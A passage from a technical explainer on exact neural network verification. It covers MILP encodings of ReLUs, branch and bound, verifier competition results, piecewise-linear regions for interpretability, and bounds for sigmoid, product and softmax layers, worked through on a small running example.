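If a = 0, the first and third constraints force r = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force r = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. In each case the remaining constraint has no effect.

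For a maximum o of inputs c₁, …, cₘ, with cᵢ between lᵢ and uᵢ, each input has a variable bᵢ that is 1 if that input wins. The constraints are

o ≥ cᵢ and o ≤ cᵢ + (1 − bᵢ)(u₋ᵢ − lᵢ) for every i, and b₁ + … + bₘ = 1,

where u₋ᵢ is the highest upper bound among the other inputs. An input whose upper bound is no higher than some other input's lower bound can be left out.

In the running example, the ReLU inputs lie in [−3, 3] and [−2, 2], and the inputs of the maximum lie in [0, 3] and [0, 2]. The complete program is to maximise o subject to:

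| Part of the network | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 |
| Dense layer and batch normalisation | z₁ = 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1, z₂ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 |
| First ReLU | r₁ ≥ 0, r₁ ≥ z₁, r₁ ≤ 3a₁, r₁ ≤ z₁ + 3(1 − a₁) |
| Second ReLU | r₂ ≥ 0, r₂ ≥ z₂, r₂ ≤ 2a₂, r₂ ≤ z₂ + 2(1 − a₂) |
| Maximum | o ≥ r₁, o ≥ r₂, o ≤ r₁ + 2(1 − b₁), o ≤ r₂ + 3(1 − b₂), b₁ + b₂ = 1 |
| Yes-or-no variables | a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂ are each 0 or 1 |

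Thanks to folding, batch normalisation needs no constraints of its own.

The maximum is o = 3 at x = (1, 0), with z₁ = r₁ = 3, z₂ = r₂ = 0, a₁ = 1 and b₁ = 1. The constraints allow no larger value, because o ≤ r₁ ≤ 3a₁ ≤ 3 if b₁ = 1, and o ≤ r₂ ≤ 2a₂ ≤ 2 if b₂ = 1.

If the specification had set a limit of 2.5, the program and its solution would be the same, but the solution would be a counterexample, because the input (1, 0) gives 3. The two inputs tested by hand earlier, (1, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), gave 2 and 2.4, so both would have passed. The inputs that violate the limit form a triangle in the corner at (1, 0) that covers 1/64 of the square, so a random test would hit it about once in 64 attempts. With thousands of input variables instead of two, the violating region can be so small that random tests practically never find it.

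The encoding needs a finite l and u for every unit, so the specification must normally bound every input. Tighter bounds also make the program easier to solve. To see why, let a take any value between 0 and 1 instead of only the two ends. The constraints r ≤ ua and r ≤ z − l(1 − a) then allow the largest r at a = (z − l)/(u − l), where both give

r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the sloping side of the triangle relaxation, so a solver that ignores the yes-or-no requirement works with exactly that triangle. Earlier encodings often used a single number M, the larger of −l and u, in place of both. For a ReLU with input z between −1 and 10, the true output at z = 0 is 0, and the triangle allows outputs up to 0.91. The encoding with M = 10 allows outputs up to 5 when the solver ignores the yes-or-no requirement.

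### Branch and bound

Mixed-integer solvers and most specialised verifiers search by branch and bound. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* describes the search as minimising a single number. For the limit of 3, an extra affine layer computes 3 minus the output, and the specification holds if the smallest possible value is not negative. The steps are easier to follow if we maximise the output, which is equivalent:

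1. Take a case, starting with the whole input set.
2. Use a relaxation to compute an upper bound on the output in this case. If the bound is within the limit, discard the case.
3. Run the network on some inputs from the case. If one of them exceeds the limit, it is a counterexample and the search ends.
4. Otherwise, split the case in two and repeat.

When no cases remain, the specification is proved.

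Interval bounds on the maximum already prove the limit of 3 in the running example, so the search would end at once. To see the other steps, replace the maximum by the looser constraint from Ehlers's verifier Planet, output ≤ r₁ + r₂. Interval bounds now give 3 + 2 = 5, which is too high. The triangles give

r₁ ≤ (z₁ + 3)/2 = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 and r₂ ≤ (z₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + x₂,

so the output is at most 3x₁ + 1. This reaches 4 and is still too high, so the search has to split an unstable unit. If we split the second ReLU first, the search runs as follows:

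| Case | Upper bound on the output | Its largest value in the square | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 3x₁ + 1 | 4 | Split on the sign of z₂ |
| z₂ ≤ 0 | 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 | 3 | Discard |
| z₂ ≥ 0 | 4x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 4 | Split on the sign of z₁ |
| z₂ ≥ 0 and z₁ ≤ 0 | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 | 2 | Discard |
| z₂ ≥ 0 and z₁ ≥ 0 | 6x₁ − 3 | 3 | Discard |

In the case z₂ ≥ 0, for example, the second ReLU is exactly z₂, and only the first still needs its triangle. The bound of 4 occurs at (1, 1), where the triangle allows r₁ = 2 although the real value is 1. Splitting the first ReLU removes that error. The search finishes after computing five bounds instead of solving eight linear programs, without considering which input to the maximum is largest. These savings grow with the size of the network, because discarding one case early removes every pattern inside it.

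With a limit of 2.5, the search should end in a counterexample. The first bound, 3x₁ + 1, is highest along the whole edge x₁ = 1. If the verifier tests the corner (1, 0), it finds an output of 3 and stops. If it tests (1, 1) instead, the output is only 2, so it has to split into cases. In the case z₂ ≤ 0, the bound is highest only at (1, 0), so the verifier tests that point and finds the violation.

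A verifier can split the input set instead of a ReLU. In the half of the square with x₁ ≤ 0.5, neither z₁ nor z₂ can exceed 1, so interval bounds limit the output to 2 there. Halving input ranges works well for networks with few inputs, but it may not finish if the limit to be proved equals the true maximum. In a square of side d at the corner (1, 0), z₂ can have either sign however small d is, and the bound from the triangle is 3 + d, which approaches 3 but never reaches it. Splitting on ReLUs avoids this problem because there are only finitely many patterns, and the bound is exact once a pattern is complete.

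### Reluplex and Planet as branch and bound

Reluplex and Planet, the two best-known complete verifiers of 2017, came from research on logic solvers rather than optimisation. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* shows that both are forms of branch and bound and differ in how they bound and split.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It gives every ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU. When searching for an output above 2.5, it might set z₁ = 2 and r₁ = 3, which satisfies the condition on the output but not the ReLU. It then changes one of the two values, which may break another constraint, and repairs that one next. If every constraint holds at once, the current values are a counterexample. Repairs can cycle, so after five repairs of the same ReLU,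 Reluplex splits it into an "on" case and an "off" case. Its relaxation has only the constraints r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r ≤ u, so it would allow an output of 5 at the start of the example.

Planet fixes units as "on" or "off" one at a time and uses a linear program with triangle relaxations to check whether the choices so far can still lead to a counterexample. Its relaxation is tighter, but it doesn't test inputs as it goes, so it reports a counterexample only after it has fixed every unit. It also has no rule for choosing which unit to split next. Both tools record impossible combinations of choices and avoid them later.

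Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system has 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. One property concerns the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others. Another property was false for the network tested, and the counterexample confirmed an error that simulations had suggested.

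In the same paper, the commercial solver Gurobi solved only three of eight simpler problems. It was fast when it did not need to split cases and timed out whenever it did. General-purpose solvers can still work well for this task, however. Tjeng and colleagues also used a general mixed-integer solver, and were 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex at finding the smallest change that makes a digit classifier fail. They took Reluplex's times from another paper, so the hardware may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Their tests suggest that the quality of the bounds explains it.

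### How much the bounds matter

Tjeng and colleagues switched off one improvement at a time while verifying a small convolutional classifier on MNIST digits, with a permitted change of 0.1 per pixel:

| Version | Seconds to compute bounds | Seconds to solve | Mean number of cases | Share timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 | 0.08 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Without progressive tightening | 7.66 | 0.11 | 1.9 | 0 |
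| Without the restricted input set | 1.49 | 56.47 | 650 | 0.5% |
| Without separate lower and upper bounds | 4,465 | 133 | 1,279 | 3% |

Progressive tightening uses quick interval arithmetic first, then a slower linear program only for ReLUs whose sign is still undecided. In the third row, the bounds cover all possible images, not just those near the image in question. These bounds are reusable, and the table leaves out the one-off hour it took to compute them. The last row uses the single number M described above. With the full method, the median number of cases was 0, so for most images the bounds alone gave the answer.

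Unstable units explain much of the difference between networks. These four digit classifiers faced the same permitted change of 0.1:

| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs, on average | Mean seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
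| One hidden layer, certified training | 500 | 298 | 312 |

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst error within the permitted change, while adversarial training uses examples from an attack. The second and third networks have the same layers, but one takes almost 40 times as long to verify as the other. The smallest network takes the longest. More than half of its ReLUs are unstable, and the verifier could not rule out any of the nine wrong labels in advance, whereas it ruled out between six and seven on average for the second network. The competition benchmark ReluSplitter makes networks harder to verify by rewriting them with more unstable ReLUs, without changing the function they compute.

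For the small convolutional classifier with certified training, Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved the rest robust. The 4.38% includes the 1.89% that the network misclassifies without any change. The best previous method had shown only that the figure was at most 5.82%, and a strong attack had found examples for 4.11%. The attack missed more when larger changes were allowed. For a network tested with changes of up to 0.4, it found examples for 39% of images, while the true figure was 49%, so a network that withstands an attack may be much less robust than it seems.

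The largest network in the study, a residual network for CIFAR-10 photographs, had 107,496 units, which made it several orders of magnitude larger than any network that a complete verifier had handled before. The verifier reached its 20-minute time limit on only 0.31% of images. However, the network's training had made it easy to verify, and it misclassified 73% of even the unaltered photographs.

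### Where exact verification stands in 2026

The leading verifiers still use branch and bound, but instead of solving a linear program for every case, they pass linear bounds backwards through the network. Each bound in the table for the running example came from this method, which substitutes one formula into another and takes the largest value of the result over the square. A graphics processor can compute such bounds for thousands of cases at once.

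The best-known tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN. The α stands for adjustable slopes. On the lower side of the triangle, any line r ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, and the tool searches for the slopes that give the best final bound. The β stands for multipliers that bring the conditions of a split into the bound. In the case z₂ ≥ 0 and z₁ ≤ 0 above, the bound of 2 ignored the condition z₁ ≤ 0. Because −0.5z₁ is not negative there,

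z₂ ≤ z₂ − 0.5z₁ = 3x₂ − 1.5 ≤ 1.5,

which is the exact maximum for that case.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, also use the same conditions to tighten the bounds inside the network. One of their two methods shrinks the input box. In the example, z₁ ≤ 0 means 4x₁ ≤ 1 + 2x₂ ≤ 3, so x₁ is at most 0.75, and the verifier can recompute every bound for the smaller box. On some problems the two methods together cut the number of cases by 96%, and both are now part of α,β-CROWN. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* applies its joint relaxation to only a few units, selected with rules designed for choosing splits. With this addition, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more robustness problems on digit classifiers.

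Ladner and colleagues report how 13 tools performed in the verification competition of July 2026. Its main track had 3,373 problems, some with curved layers. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. PyRAT solved 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637.

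The next table shows the number of problems these four tools solved in some of the sets with ReLU and convolutional networks:

| Problem set | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 |
| 3-SAT formulas as ReLU networks | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 | 137 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 | 136 |
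| VGG-16 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Certified training | 60 | 38 | 33 | 16 | 20 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem within about two minutes each, including the kinds that Reluplex had taken hours to solve or failed to solve. The second row uses networks like those in the NP-completeness proof, with up to 100 variables. Three of the four tools solved every problem in that row, because worst-case hardness does not make every formula of that size hard.

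For the batch-normalised ResNets, the time limit was 100 seconds per problem. The organisers of these sets had removed every image that a simple bound could verify, so the success rates of 80% and 89% do not apply to randomly chosen images. Finding counterexamples was easier than proving properties. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that attacks the network and then computes bounds without any splitting, found the same 33 counterexamples for the CIFAR-100 ResNets as α,β-CROWN. However, it proved none of the properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

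α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for VGG-16, by far the largest network in the table, but 18 proofs are little evidence of how the network behaves on other images.

The certified-training set comes from a larger study of six convolutional classifiers. For each network, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, or 5%, and those tasks alone used almost 35 days of computing. The rate was 14% for one network, a wider version of another that had 7%. Both classify CIFAR-10 photographs with a permitted change of 2/255 per pixel:

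| Network | Accuracy without changes | Proved correct and robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The standard network looks more robust, but the timeouts leave this undecided. If every timed-out case were robust, the wider network would be ahead, at 74.61% to the standard network's 72.62%. A timeout doesn't show whether a specification is true, so even a complete verifier can fail to settle a simple comparison like this one.

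Completeness also depends on correct code. The competition checks reported counterexamples by running the network, and it counted one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, none for Vibecheck and 94 for NeuralSAT.

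## Reading the network piece by piece

Branch and bound proves properties without listing a network's pieces. The pieces are still useful for tasks such as mapping a network's decisions exactly or explaining a single output.

### The formula at one input

In the running example, the input (1, 0.5) gives z₁ = 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1 = 2 and z₂ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 = 1 after folding, so both ReLUs are on and the first has the larger output. With this pattern fixed, every layer becomes a matrix. The ReLU layer becomes a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off, and the maximum becomes the row (1, 0), which selects the first unit. Multiplying these matrices with the dense layer gives the output 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1. The pattern, and therefore the formula, holds wherever z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 and z₁ ≥ z₂.

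Deeper networks need more multiplication but no new ideas. With two hidden layers of ReLUs, let D₁ and D₂ be their diagonal matrices. The network equals

W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

so its matrix is W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁. Each ReLU also contributes one inequality, which requires its input to be positive or negative according to the pattern. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, give the general formula for any piecewise linear activation.

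In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) work through a network with inputs x and y and two layers of three ReLUs each. Suppose the first two units in each layer are on and the third is off. The first layer then outputs (x, y, 0), the second outputs (y − x, y, 0), and the network subtracts y from y − x to get −x. Each unit's on or off state gives one inequality, and the six inequalities together reduce to y > x > 0.

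Deep learning software can find the formula without multiplying out the matrices. The gradient of an output with respect to the input is that output's row of the matrix, as long as the input is not on a boundary. At (1, 0.5) the gradient is (4, −2), and the constant is 2 − (4 × 1 − 2 × 0.5) = −1. Finding the inequalities takes more computation, because it requires a separate gradient for each unit. For a network with 100,000 ReLUs and 3,072 inputs, the inequalities contain over 300 million coefficients.

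### The three pieces of the running example

An activation pattern may cover only part of a piece. At (1, 0.5) the second ReLU is on, but if it switches off, the first still wins the maximum and the formula stays the same. The eight activation patterns divide the unit square into five regions, and merging those with the same formula leaves three pieces:

| Output | Where it applies | Corners | Share of the square |
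|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | (0, 0), (0.25, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) | 5/16 |
| 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1 | 4x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ 1 and 2x₁ − 4x₂ ≥ −1 | (0.25, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.75), (0.5, 0.5) | 6/16 |
| 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and 2x₁ − 4x₂ ≤ −1 | (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0.75), (1, 1), (0, 1) | 5/16 |

The whole network therefore computes max(0, 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1, 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2). An affine function on a polygon is largest at a corner, so evaluating the corners also proves the upper bound of 3.

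### Exact maps of two-dimensional slices

A network with many inputs usually has too many pieces to list, but a plane through its input space may cross few enough. Sotoudeh and Thakur start with a polygon in the plane and pass its corners through the network one layer at a time. They cut a polygon in two where a ReLU's input changes sign inside it. Affine maps preserve proportions along an edge, so a cut a third of the way along an edge inside the network is also a third of the way along the matching edge in the input plane.

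They applied this to an ACAS Xu aircraft network, fixing both aircraft's speeds and the intruder's heading while varying its position. Eight such slices had between 30,769 and 38,965 pieces each and took 10 to 13 seconds apiece to compute. Within a piece, the border between two advisories is a straight line, so the map of the network's advice is exact. They also ran the approximate verifier DeepPoly on a grid of 10,000 boxes per slice, which took over two minutes per slice and still left gaps in the map.

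The exact maps showed a band behind and to the left of the aircraft where the network advised a weak left turn, towards the intruder. Testing individual points could also find such a band, but not its exact edges.

The same method can analyze a controller over multiple time steps. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed every state that a system could reach after one step, then used those states as the starting set for the next. With a one-hour limit, they checked 25 steps for a quadcopter and 13 for a satellite, while Reluplex checked 6 and 4. For the pendulum, they found a violation at step 51, while Reluplex reached only step 2. Reluplex had to start again for each additional step. The exact method is practical for these three systems because each has only two state variables.

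Their third use was to repair a network by changing a few weights. Changing a weight normally moves the boundaries between pieces as well as changing the formulas inside them. To avoid this, they kept two copies of the weights, one to determine which ReLUs are on and the other to compute the values. Changing only the second copy leaves the boundaries in place. A linear condition then holds throughout a piece if it holds at the corners, so the repair only has to consider a finite list of points, often more than 30,000, to cover infinitely many inputs.

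They tried three repairs on the aircraft network, each changing about five weights. The table shows the share of conditions met on the repaired slice and on another slice where both aircraft flew 50 km/h faster:

| Repair | Repaired slice, before and after | Faster slice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove stray pockets of strong turns | 99.6%, 99.994% | 99.3%, 99.7% |
| Remove the band of weak left turns | 99.6%, 99.98% | 99.7%, 99.8% |
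| Make the left and right borders symmetrical | 88.5%, 97.0% | 88.9%, 95.6% |

The repairs carried over to the faster slice, but one of them created a small new area of "strong right" advice there. A repaired network may also stop being piecewise linear in the sense used here, because its output jumps if the two copies of the weights give different values for a unit at the point where it switches on.

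### How many pieces there are

Depth can multiply the number of linear pieces because a layer can fold its input space. For example, the map from (x₁, x₂) to (|x₁|, |x₂|) sends all four quadrants onto one, so any boundary the next layer adds there appears in all four quadrants of the original input. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues use this idea to build networks with exponentially many pieces in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014).

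With two inputs, a single layer of 40 ReLUs divides the plane into at most 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 regions, because each ReLU contributes one straight line. In five layers of eight, each of the first four layers can fold 16 squares onto one, and the last can divide that square into 37 regions. The deeper network can therefore have 16⁴ × 37 regions, or about 2.4 million.

Those weights are carefully chosen, and ordinary networks have far fewer regions. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) bounds the average number of activation patterns in networks with random weights. The analysis suggests that a plane through the input space of a network with n ReLUs crosses about n²/2 regions, regardless of depth.

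In their experiments on MNIST digits, the number of regions started near this value and changed little in training. They also trained a network with three layers of 32 ReLUs to memorise random labels for random points in the plane, a task where having many regions helps. The formula predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and training never raised the count by more than a small factor. The aircraft slices also fit the formula. For 300 ReLUs, it predicts 45,000 regions in a whole plane, slightly more than Sotoudeh and Thakur found in their bounded slices.

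Listing every piece of an image classifier is still impractical despite these results. The low counts are for lines and planes, and the number of regions rises steeply with the number of inputs. For 96 ReLUs and 784 inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's bound is 2⁹⁶, which is the number of on/off combinations.

Even counting the pieces is hard. Stargalla and colleagues show that for networks with one hidden layer, an exact count is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic formula. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard to decide whether the network has more than one piece. Counting is hard because units can cancel. For example, ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) equals u, so two ReLUs may add no kink. For deeper networks, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the count even to within an exponential factor.

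Stargalla and colleagues also compare six definitions of a piece. Their example network with six ReLUs has seven activation patterns, five of which occur on regions with nonzero area. The network computes only three different formulas, but one of them applies on a region that is not convex, so it takes four polyhedra to cover the plane with a single formula on each.

### What a local formula explains

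Chu and colleagues propose explaining a network's decision on an input with the linear formula that applies there. For an image classifier, each class score's formula has one weight per pixel, and a large weight means that the pixel matters to that score. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the meaningful weights are those obtained by subtracting one class's formula from another's.

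They tested the idea on networks with ten hidden ReLUs, trained to tell ankle boots from bags or coats from pullovers in small greyscale images. They compared it with LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's outputs around an input. The outputs of LIME's model often differed from the network's, especially on coats and pullovers, whereas the exact formula matched them by construction. For about half the images, the nearest other image had exactly the same explanation because both lay in the same linear piece.

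Their method found 78 activation patterns for boots and bags and 23 for coats and pullovers, out of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. It collects patterns only from the training images, so it doesn't count every piece. With 784 inputs, the eight units in the first layer would normally produce all 2⁸ = 256 combinations somewhere in the input space.

An exact formula can mislead outside the region where it holds. In the running example at (1, 0.5), x₂ has a coefficient of −2, so raising it lowers the output. Past x₂ = 0.75 the coefficient is +2, so raising it raises the output. The first formula alone would wrongly suggest that raising x₂ lowers the output in almost a third of the square. The inequalities that define where the formula holds are therefore part of the explanation. Here they guarantee the formula as long as neither input changes by more than 1/6.

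For large networks this guarantee may cover very little. Hanin and Rolnick's companion paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), proves that in a randomly initialised network the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of units. This lower bound shrinks as networks grow, and in their experiments training did not change the distance much, so two photographs that look identical to a person can lie in different pieces, with different formulas.

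The formulas may also be hard to read. Chu and colleagues found that the weights for coats and pullovers were cluttered. When they retrained the network with non-negative, sparse weights, the important pixels formed recognisable collars and shoulders, and test accuracy fell only from 86.8% to 86.7%. One piece of the new network contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, so a single formula gave the network's output for almost all of them.

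A formula works best as an explanation in that case. If each image has its own piece, the formula describes only how the output responds to tiny changes in that image, not why the network treats similar images alike. The aircraft maps were informative because they combined more than 30,000 formulas. No single formula would have shown the band of bad advice.

### Groups of pieces as units of meaning

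Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, interpret networks through groups of neighbouring pieces. Researchers often try to interpret single units, but many units respond to unrelated things. One unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Two pieces that share a boundary usually differ in the state of one ReLU, so their affine maps tend to be similar. Black and colleagues suggest that a group of such pieces may correspond to one concept even when a single unit does not.

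They tested three predictions:

- **Groups have single meanings.** They clustered the activation patterns of the language model GPT-2 and found groups for decimal points in numbers and for spans of time, for example. However, directions in activation space, found by a standard method that ignores pieces, also had mostly single meanings. The result is therefore weak evidence that pieces are the better unit.
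- **Boundaries separate concepts.** In InceptionV1, boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, grew in later layers, and did not appear in an untrained network.
- **Dense boundaries mark where meaning changes.** They scaled an image's activations up and down and expected the predicted class to change where boundaries were dense. Boundaries were densest about halfway towards zero, yet the class also changed at large scales, where there were few boundaries. Black and colleagues call this prediction only partially supported.

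They are unsure whether the gains justify the extra complexity.

GPT-2 uses GELU, which has no linear pieces, so its "activation patterns" only record which units exceed a threshold. Black and colleagues argue that the piecewise-linear view still applies if the boundaries are treated as soft. A ReLU outputs either 0 or its input u, while GELU(u) = u · Φ(u) is a mixture of the two, with weight Φ(u) on u. At u = 3 the weight is 0.999, so the unit is almost fully on. At u = 0.5 the weight is 0.69 and the output is 0.35.

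This description of GELU is reasonable, but it does not restore an exact affine map, so the corner checks used for the aircraft network no longer prove anything. Black and colleagues do not settle how to treat attention, although freezing the attention weights at their values for one input makes that step linear.

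## What to do when a layer is curved

There are three ways to get a proof for a network with curved layers: bounding those layers, approximating them with piecewise linear ones, or changing the network. Interpretability researchers often freeze the curved parts at one input instead, which makes the network linear but proves nothing about other inputs.

### Bounding a curve between two lines

The ReLU triangle is a special case of a general method. Song and colleagues define a linear relaxation of an activation as two lines that bound its graph from below and above over the interval that contains its input. A verifier can substitute these lines backwards through the network, as it does for a ReLU.

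Take unit 2 of the running example and replace its ReLU with a sigmoid. Its input, z₂ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2, lies between −2 and 2, and on that interval

0.472 + 0.204z₂ ≤ sigmoid(z₂) ≤ 0.528 + 0.204z₂.

The upper line starts at the left end of the graph, where the sigmoid is 0.119, and touches the curve near z₂ = 0.92. The lower line is its mirror image. (Rounding the constants outwards keeps both bounds valid.) Substituting the formula for z₂ gives

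sigmoid(z₂) ≤ 0.408x₁ + 0.408x₂ + 0.12,

which is at most 0.936 on the unit square. The true maximum is 0.881.

Splitting the interval brings the lines closer together, but it helps less than it does for a ReLU. The table shows the largest gap between the upper and lower bounds after splitting [−2, 2] into equal parts:

| Parts | Width of each | Sigmoid | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.055 | 1 |
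| 2 | 2 | 0.041 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.012 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.003 | 0 |

The ReLU starts with a much larger gap than the sigmoid, but a single split removes it. Each further halving of the sigmoid's input interval cuts its gap to about a quarter, but never to zero.

A verifier for curved networks therefore has to decide where to split as well as which unit to split. GenBaB, Shi and colleagues' method, computes good split points for each type of function in advance and looks them up during the search. To choose a unit, it uses the linear bounds it already has to estimate how much each split would help. It can also split the inputs of a multiplication. According to Ladner and colleagues, GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN.

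### Bounding a product

Suppose a lies between l and u, and b lies between m and v. Both a − l and b − m are then at least 0, so their product is too. Expanding it gives

ab ≥ ma + lb − lm,

which is linear in a and b. The other three combinations of bounds give three more inequalities, known as McCormick inequalities. If a and b both lie in [0, 1], the four are ab ≥ 0, ab ≥ a + b − 1, ab ≤ a and ab ≤ b. At a = b = 0.5 they allow any product from 0 to 0.5, while the true value is 0.25. The gap is proportional to the width of each range, so halving both ranges cuts it to a quarter.

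These inequalities do not account for any dependence between the two factors. If both factors equal the same number t between −1 and 1, the inequalities allow a product of −1 at t = 0, although t² is never negative. This loss of precision is common in transformers because the query and key in an attention layer depend on the same input.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) write each activation as a polynomial in shared variables that range from −1 to 1. The product of two polynomials is another polynomial, so t times t stays t², and the method can use the fact that a square is at least 0. In the first layer of a small transformer, the share of cases in which this method certified which token receives the most attention was about 28 percentage points higher than with linear bounds. However, multiplying two 100-term polynomials can produce 10,000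 terms, so in deeper networks the method keeps only the largest terms and bounds the rest.

A verifier can bound layer normalisation by splitting it into squares, a square root, a division and a multiplication, and bounding each in turn. The bounds become very loose if the variance might be close to zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore also use a limit that holds for every input. With d features, scale γ and shift β, each output is within |γ|√(d − 1) of β. For the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 768 features, this distance is about 28|γ|. The limit stops the bounds from growing indefinitely, but it is far too loose to prove much alone.

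### Bounding softmax

An attention layer averages the tokens' values, weighted by the softmax of their scores. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 4, and each score lies between 0 and ln 2, so its exponential lies between 1 and 2. We want to find the lowest possible average.

A simple method bounds each weight separately. A weight is smallest, at 1/5, when its own exponential is 1 and the other two are 2. It is largest, at 1/2, when its own exponential is 2 and the other two are 1. Using the smallest weights for the second and third tokens, the average is at least 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1. But the first token's weight is at most 0.5, so the three weights would sum to at most 0.9. Zhang and colleagues require the weights to sum to 1. The lowest average then comes from weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which raises the bound to 1.1.

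The exact answer is 1.2, and *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives a fast way to compute it. If we raise one exponential and hold the others constant, the average only rises or only falls, so the lowest average must occur with every exponential at either the top or the bottom of its range. For K tokens that leaves 2ᴷ combinations. The paper proves that only K + 1 of them matter. In each of these, some number of the lowest-value tokens take their highest exponentials and the rest take their lowest.

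| Exponentials | Average |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 5/4 = 1.25 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 6/5 = 1.2 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 10/6 ≈ 1.67 |

With 128 tokens there are 129 candidates instead of 2¹²⁸.

The result is exact only for this step. It assumes that the scores vary independently, but in a real network they all depend on the same input, so the combination of scores that produces this result may be impossible. The calculation also needs fixed values, so the verifier first replaces each token's value with a lower bound. No method that uses only these lower bounds and the range of each score can give a tighter result.

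On selected small attention blocks, a verifier built on this step took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per case. Linear bounds with optimised slopes took 1.5 to 3.7 seconds, and branch and bound took 268 to 395 seconds, with a limit of ten minutes. The table shows the share of correctly classified MNIST digits that the new verifier and the standard linear method, CROWN, could certify, for small attention models that cut each image into 16 patches:

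| Task | Permitted change per pixel | CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| All ten digits | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The improvement is large, but the rates for all ten digits are far below the roughly 96% that Tjeng and colleagues reached for a ReLU classifier with a permitted change of 0.1. Softmax explains only part of the gap, because that network used certified training and their method splits the problem into cases. Longer sequences are also hard to certify. In a test on artificial data with a permitted change of 0.02, the new bounds were the tightest at every length but certified nothing with 32 or more tokens.

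A tool without support for softmax can rewrite it using functions of one variable. For three tokens, *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) uses

p₁ = sigmoid(−L), where L = d₂ + softplus(d₃ − d₂),

and d₂ and d₃ are the second and third scores minus the first. The formula depends only on differences between scores, so a change that raises all the scores equally cancels out before any bounding takes place.

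### Approximating the curve with straight pieces

The second option is to replace each curve with a piecewise linear function and use an exact method on the result. The proof then has to allow for the difference between the curve and its replacement.

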